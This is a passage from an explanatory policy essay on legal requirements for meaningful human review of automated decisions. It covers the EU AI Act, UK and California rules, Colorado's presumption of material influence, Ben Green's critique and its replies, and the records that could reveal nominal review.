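The developer must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, override or reverse the output, and stop the system. The developer builds in the measures that are technically feasible and identifies others for the deployer to carry out.

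The deployer must follow the developer's instructions and assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority" and the necessary support. It must also monitor the system, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and tell workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system at work.

A developer could meet its oversight duties by building an excellent override button, and the deployer could still give a well-trained overseer 2,500 files a day, or ten seconds each. A regulator could argue that this overseer lacks "the necessary support", but Article 26 also preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. With some exceptions for policing and border control, nobody may act on a match until two competent people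 have separately verified it.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. After that, a large company that breaches them can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Nobody can yet say whether the duties improve human review, because no regulator has been able to enforce them.

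The imaginary insurer may never have to comply with them, because the Act's list includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but not home insurance claims. A customer whose roof has leaked would have to rely on the GDPR, ordinary insurance law and the insurer's own promises.

### Defining involvement

The United Kingdom inherited Article 22 and has since rewritten it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying that test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. The government can specify in regulations what does or doesn't count as meaningful.

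The new wording should make it harder to pass off a ten-second approval as a human decision. But the Act also lets organisations make most significant decisions by software alone, provided that they inform people and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. It keeps tighter limits for sensitive data, such as health records. An insurer whose review fails the test would often have to offer an appeal, but not improve the review.

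California's privacy regulator has written a more detailed definition, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), a reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If a business meets all three conditions, the rules on automated decisions don't apply to it.

That exclusion gives a business a reason to invest in real review, but also a reason to claim that it has done so. A handler might know how to read a risk score and be free to reverse the refusal, but only glance at the file. Whether the exclusion applies then depends on whether a glance counts as analysis, and the business decides this first, when it works out whether the rules cover its system.

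### Colorado makes the employer prove it

Colorado's Automated Decision-Making Technology Act, SB26-189, also takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers decisions in areas such as employment, housing, lending and insurance if an automated output "materially influences" them, meaning that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. The law firm ZwillGen points out that, unlike California's privacy rules, the Act has no blanket exclusion for decisions that a person reviews.

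That left the state's attorney general to decide how to tell whether a score had influenced a person. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, asked the state to presume that general-purpose AI tools fall outside the Act when a human "retains full decision authority". The attorney general instead adopted rules in November based on the opposite presumption.

Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, quotes the adopted text. Under Rule 6.2, if a tool produces a score, rank or recommendation about a person and the employer reviews it before or during the decision, the output is "presumed to Materially Influence" that decision. The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence about whoever decided. The evidence can include showing that this person:

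- independently reviewed substantial information other than the AI's output;
- "had the time reasonably necessary" to do so;
- had the authority to carry out their own review;
- had expertise in the subject;
- made a decision that was inconsistent with the output.

In an example in Rule 6.3, a hiring manager examines work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees their AI scores. The presumption applies because the manager saw the scores, but the employer can probably rebut it "so long as the hiring manager can provide evidence of the review". If the manager just hires the top name on a ranked list, the employer has nothing to rebut it with. Staney also quotes the law firm Fisher Phillips: "Saying 'a human made the final call' is not, by itself, a rebuttal."

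Suppose an employer has 87 applicants, and an AI tool ranks them so that a manager can interview ten. For those ten, the employer could produce interview notes, comments on the work samples, calendar entries and a record that the manager was free to choose anyone. It is harder to show that the manager reviewed the other 77. Reading each of their applications for eight minutes would have taken more than ten hours and should have left notes. If the system's log shows that the manager opened the ranking at 9:00 and had rejected all 77 by 9:05, each applicant got about four seconds, and evidence about the ten interviews won't show that the others were properly reviewed.

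Time is the condition that lawmakers most often leave out, although it is usually the easiest one for an employer to cut.

| Rule | What it expects of the person | Mentions time? | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, with the 2018 guidance | Considers the relevant data; has competence and authority to change the decision | No | May 2018 |
| California SB 1120 | Licensed and competent; considers the patient's history and circumstances | No | January 2025 |
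| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | "Meaningful" involvement | No | February 2026 |
| California privacy rules | Can interpret the output, analyses other information, can change the decision | No | January 2027 |
| Colorado Rule 6.2 | Independent review with expertise, authority and enough time | Yes | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Competence, training, authority and support | No | December 2027 at the earliest |

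Business groups think Colorado's presumption is unfair to good reviewers. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce about an October draft, Crenshaw (2026) objected that the presumption would apply to a trained reviewer who reached the same conclusion as the tool on independent grounds. Crenshaw wrote that this "penalizes accuracy rather than measuring it" and weakens the incentive to have people review decisions at all.

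In that draft, the presumption depended partly on whether the decision matched the output. In the adopted wording that Staney quotes, it depends on whether the employer reviewed the output, and a decision that differs from the output counts as evidence for the employer. A reviewer who agrees with a good tool therefore still has one fewer way to rebut the presumption than one who disagrees with it. An employer might encourage managers to overrule the tool occasionally just to create that evidence.

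But without some evidence of how a person decided, an outsider can't tell whether they agreed with a score independently or just followed it, and the person may not know either. The analysts who worked with Anthropic's agent mostly adopted its choices and seldom mentioned it when they explained their own. Given that result, it seems reasonable to presume that a score influenced someone who saw it. An employer could probably avoid this presumption by having managers record their decisions before anyone opens the scores, which might also improve the decisions.

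If an employer loses the argument about influence, the Act applies, but losing is also not a penalty in itself. The employer must then tell a rejected candidate within 30 days what part the tool played, and offer a human review where this is commercially reasonable. It can therefore either document a proper review of all 77 rejected applicants or send notices to all of them. If 5% of them then asked for a review, the appeal rate Cigna expected, the employer would have about four cases to review. Many employers will presumably send the notices, so Colorado's rules may do more to create appeals than to improve the original decisions.

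### What an appeal in Colorado involves

According to Staney, the employer must confirm a request for human review within 10 days and finish the review within 45, without AI assistance. *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the adopted rules also specify when a company may refuse a request.

The Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), called for a reviewer who, where feasible, had not made the original decision and did not work under the person who had. It barred managers from steering the reviewer or retaliating against them. To decide whether a review was commercially reasonable, a company would weigh seven factors, including the harm to the person, whether the harm could be reversed, the cost of the review and the company's size.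 A company that claimed a review was unreasonable had to prove it. The draft presumed that review was reasonable when the decision was a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need.

Two examples in the draft show how much the answer could vary. In one, a landlord's software recommends against renewing a tenant's lease because of recorded violations, but an investigation had cleared the tenant of some of them. The reviewer has to consider the tenant's new evidence, since running the software again would repeat the mistake. In the other, a shop refuses an applicant a store credit card. The reviewer checks that the software worked properly, sees that the applicant's credit score was below the threshold, and confirms the refusal without examining anything else.

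The second review could catch a technical fault but not a bad threshold or a case that deserved an exception. It costs little and may be proportionate for a store card, but calling both reviews "meaningful human review" gives the applicant a poor idea of what to expect.

An applicant also has to know what to challenge. In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment filed with the state, the graduate student Kerry Thornhill argued that a right to review requires more than an invitation to appeal, because people must be able to identify the grounds for a decision and investigate possible errors. A customer cannot answer an insurance refusal explained only by "policy conditions", but a customer who is told that the AI dated the ceiling stain to before the storm can send a photograph from the previous month.

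Colorado's enforcement powers are modest. According to a summary on Mondaq, only the attorney general can enforce the Act and, until 2030, must usually give an organisation 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed, unless it is knowing or repeated. Crenshaw reports that the state plans to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations adjust. A court order has also put enforcement on hold until two weeks after a judge rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI. Staney noted on 3 December that the adopted rules were not yet final. There can be no compliance data until the Act takes effect.

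### Green's objection to requiring oversight

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, thinks most of these laws take the wrong approach from the start. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and made two connected criticisms.

The first problem is that people can't do what the policies expect of them. Lawmakers tell officials to use their discretion and assume they will notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes, but the evidence suggests that people often defer to bad advice, overrule good advice, or bring in biases of their own.

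The second is about what follows when governments rely on oversight that doesn't work. A human reviewer makes a questionable algorithm look safe enough to use. If it then harms someone, the agency can say that its staff made the final decision, and the vendor can say that its product only gave advice. Neither has to explain why the agency used the algorithm. Jauhiainen (2025) similarly warns in *Effective human oversight in Artificial Intelligence* that poorly implemented oversight can become a symbolic measure that gives a false sense of security.

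Green would require an agency to justify using any algorithm for a decision before adopting one, and to show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then examine that justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. If tests showed that caseworkers couldn't detect the algorithm's errors, the agency could not list the caseworkers as a safeguard.

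Under the same procedure, the imaginary insurer could not have tested its handlers at six minutes a claim to win approval and then employed only enough of them to spend thirty seconds on each.

Colorado has moved away from this approach. According to the law firm Davis Polk, its new law omits the risk-management programmes, impact assessments and duty of reasonable care that the law it replaced would have required. The new law relies more on disclosure and on what happens after a decision goes against someone. The EU AI Act keeps more duties that apply before a system is used. Public bodies and some private deployers will have to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights and describe in that assessment how they will carry out human oversight, but they need not show experimentally that the overseers catch errors.

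### Replies to Green

Some defenders of a right to human review base it on grounds other than accuracy. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price distinguish several jobs that a person in an automated system might do. The person can correct errors, but can also protect the dignity of those affected, justify a decision to them or take responsibility for it. A claimant who explains to a handler why the old photographs are missing has been heard, even if the handler confirms the refusal, and error rates don't measure that benefit.

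This is a good reason to keep appeals, but a poor defence of silent review, which never gives the customer a hearing. Crootof, Kaminski and Price want lawmakers to state which job they expect the human to do. That would show that many thirty-second reviews serve no purpose.

Another reply is that reviewers fail because organisations give them bad conditions, which law can improve. Colorado's inclusion of time and expertise fits this view. The view is partly right, but good conditions don't guarantee good corrections. The doctors who followed flawed advice had training and about twelve minutes per case, and many radiologists judged less accurately than the AI. Whether reviewers make good corrections has to be tested in the particular job, which is much of what Green asks for.

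Jauhiainen, drawing on a review of the literature, suggests that holding overseers accountable can make them process information more carefully. This might work for a handler who has enough time and the right to overrule the system, but for one who has neither, accountability would create the moral crumple zone that Elish describes.

The justification Green proposes could become a formality. A minister who has promised savings from a new system will want a favourable assessment, and officials know how to write one. Green relies on public scrutiny and democratic approval to prevent this, but private insurers aren't accountable to voters. A regulator could review their systems if it had the staff to read the test results and the power to refuse approval. Requiring such a review for every automated decision would also delay some systems that make fewer mistakes than the people they replace.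 The requirement seems easier to defend for decisions that can deprive someone of a home, a job or medical treatment than for a claim over a small vet's bill.

### What a penalty would have to achieve

A legal duty changes the insurer's financial incentive only if breaking it is likely to be expensive. In the earlier invented example, cutting review from six minutes to thirty seconds gained the insurer $26,667 a day after paying for the extra errors that came back, or about $6.7 million over a year of 250 working days. If the fine for nominal review were $15 million, the regulator would have to catch and fine the insurer about once every two and a quarter years to cancel that gain. With one fine every ten years, the insurer would keep about $52 million of its $67 million gain.

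A fine would also damage the company's reputation and embarrass its directors. The chance of being caught matters at least as much as the size of the fine, so a regulator that routinely saw the right records could achieve more with a smaller penalty.

### Insurers, buyers, unions and auditors

Other organisations can also put pressure on a deployer, sometimes sooner than a regulator can. Liability insurers, for example, could charge more to a company that can't show that its reviewers catch errors. But insurers care about errors that lead to a payout. If only 5% of wrong refusals ever cost the company money, its premium will reflect those, and not the ones that families gave up contesting. Insurance can strengthen a legal duty, but it won't do much where people can't enforce their rights.

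Companies can also use contracts to pass the cost of errors to someone else. Colorado's Act limits this by voiding clauses that would indemnify a party for its own discriminatory use of automated decisions, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). A deployer therefore still has a reason to be careful, because it can't use a contract to make the software vendor pay for the deployer's own discrimination.

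Buyers have the most power before they sign a contract. They can insist on an override function, a log of which documents each reviewer opened, and a way to insert test cases. Colorado's August draft would help them because it called for developers to supply instructions on monitoring a system and, where applicable, on human review. Public bodies and private insurers can both make these terms a condition of purchase, but an insurer that wants to refuse claims cheaply has little reason to ask for a log that would show how it does so.

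Unions have an advantage because their members know how long the work really takes. An agreement could cap the number of files per handler, or forbid managers from counting reversals against someone's productivity. Legal limits on workload also have a precedent. After a long campaign by a nurses' union, California set minimum nurse-to-patient ratios for its hospitals in 2004. The interests of staff and customers only partly overlap here, since a union might defend fifteen handlers' jobs even after tests had shown that the handlers made the decisions worse.

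The usefulness of an independent audit depends on what it examines. The start-up that Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos studied had a certificate under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. They explain that the certificate covers an organisation's processes, whereas the EU AI Act sets requirements for each system, such as what it must log. An insurer could therefore hold the certificate even if its claims handlers never opened a photograph.

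Since 2023, New York City has required employers to get an independent bias audit before using certain automated hiring tools, and to publish a summary. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024) and found 18 published audits and 13 of the required notices to candidates. They couldn't tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does, so one that believes its recruiters make the real decisions can choose not to publish an audit.

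The study doesn't measure whether anyone's review was meaningful, but it points to a weakness in rules that organisations can avoid by claiming a human was involved. Colorado's presumption addresses that weakness directly, at least on paper. If a manager saw the score, the law is presumed to cover the employer, who needs evidence to show otherwise.

### Records that would reveal nominal review

A regulator, auditor or union could learn a lot from records that most case-management software can already produce. Colorado's August draft would have made companies keep some of them for each appeal, including the reviewer's identity and training, timestamps, the evidence available, whether the reviewer overrode the output, and written reasons. To expose nominal review of the original decisions, an organisation would need to keep similar records for everyday cases as well:

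- **Time per case**, as a full distribution. An average of six minutes could hide a few half-hour reviews and hundreds that took ten seconds.
- **Documents opened.** A handler can leave a file on the screen during lunch, so time alone proves little. A refusal that turns on a photograph nobody opened is much stronger evidence.
- **Cases per reviewer on the busiest days**, such as those after a storm, when review is most likely to give way.
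- **Override rates**, by reviewer and type of claim, along with what happened to people who overrode the AI often. If they lost bonuses, their authority existed mainly in the manual.
- **Results on planted errors**, meaning old or altered cases with known answers that the organisation mixes into the normal queue.
- **Reversals on appeal**, broken down by groups such as customers' first language, together with the share of people who appealed.

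The override rate is probably the most popular of these measures and the easiest to misread. Suppose the insurer's AI gets 400 of 10,000 claims wrong. Careful handlers catch 240 of the errors and mistakenly overturn 96 correct decisions, so they reverse 336 claims, or 3.4%. A hurried team that wanted to look independent could reverse 336 claims at random and have the same override rate, but it would catch only about 13 errors and overturn about 323 correct decisions.

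The insurer can quickly tell the two teams apart by planting errors. Out of 50, the careful handlers should catch about 30 and the random team about two. The test cases would have to resemble the AI's real mistakes, including the dull ones, and the insurer would have to make sure no planted refusal reached a customer. It would also have to plant the errors on ordinary days without warning, because a team that knew when the test was coming would check more carefully that day.
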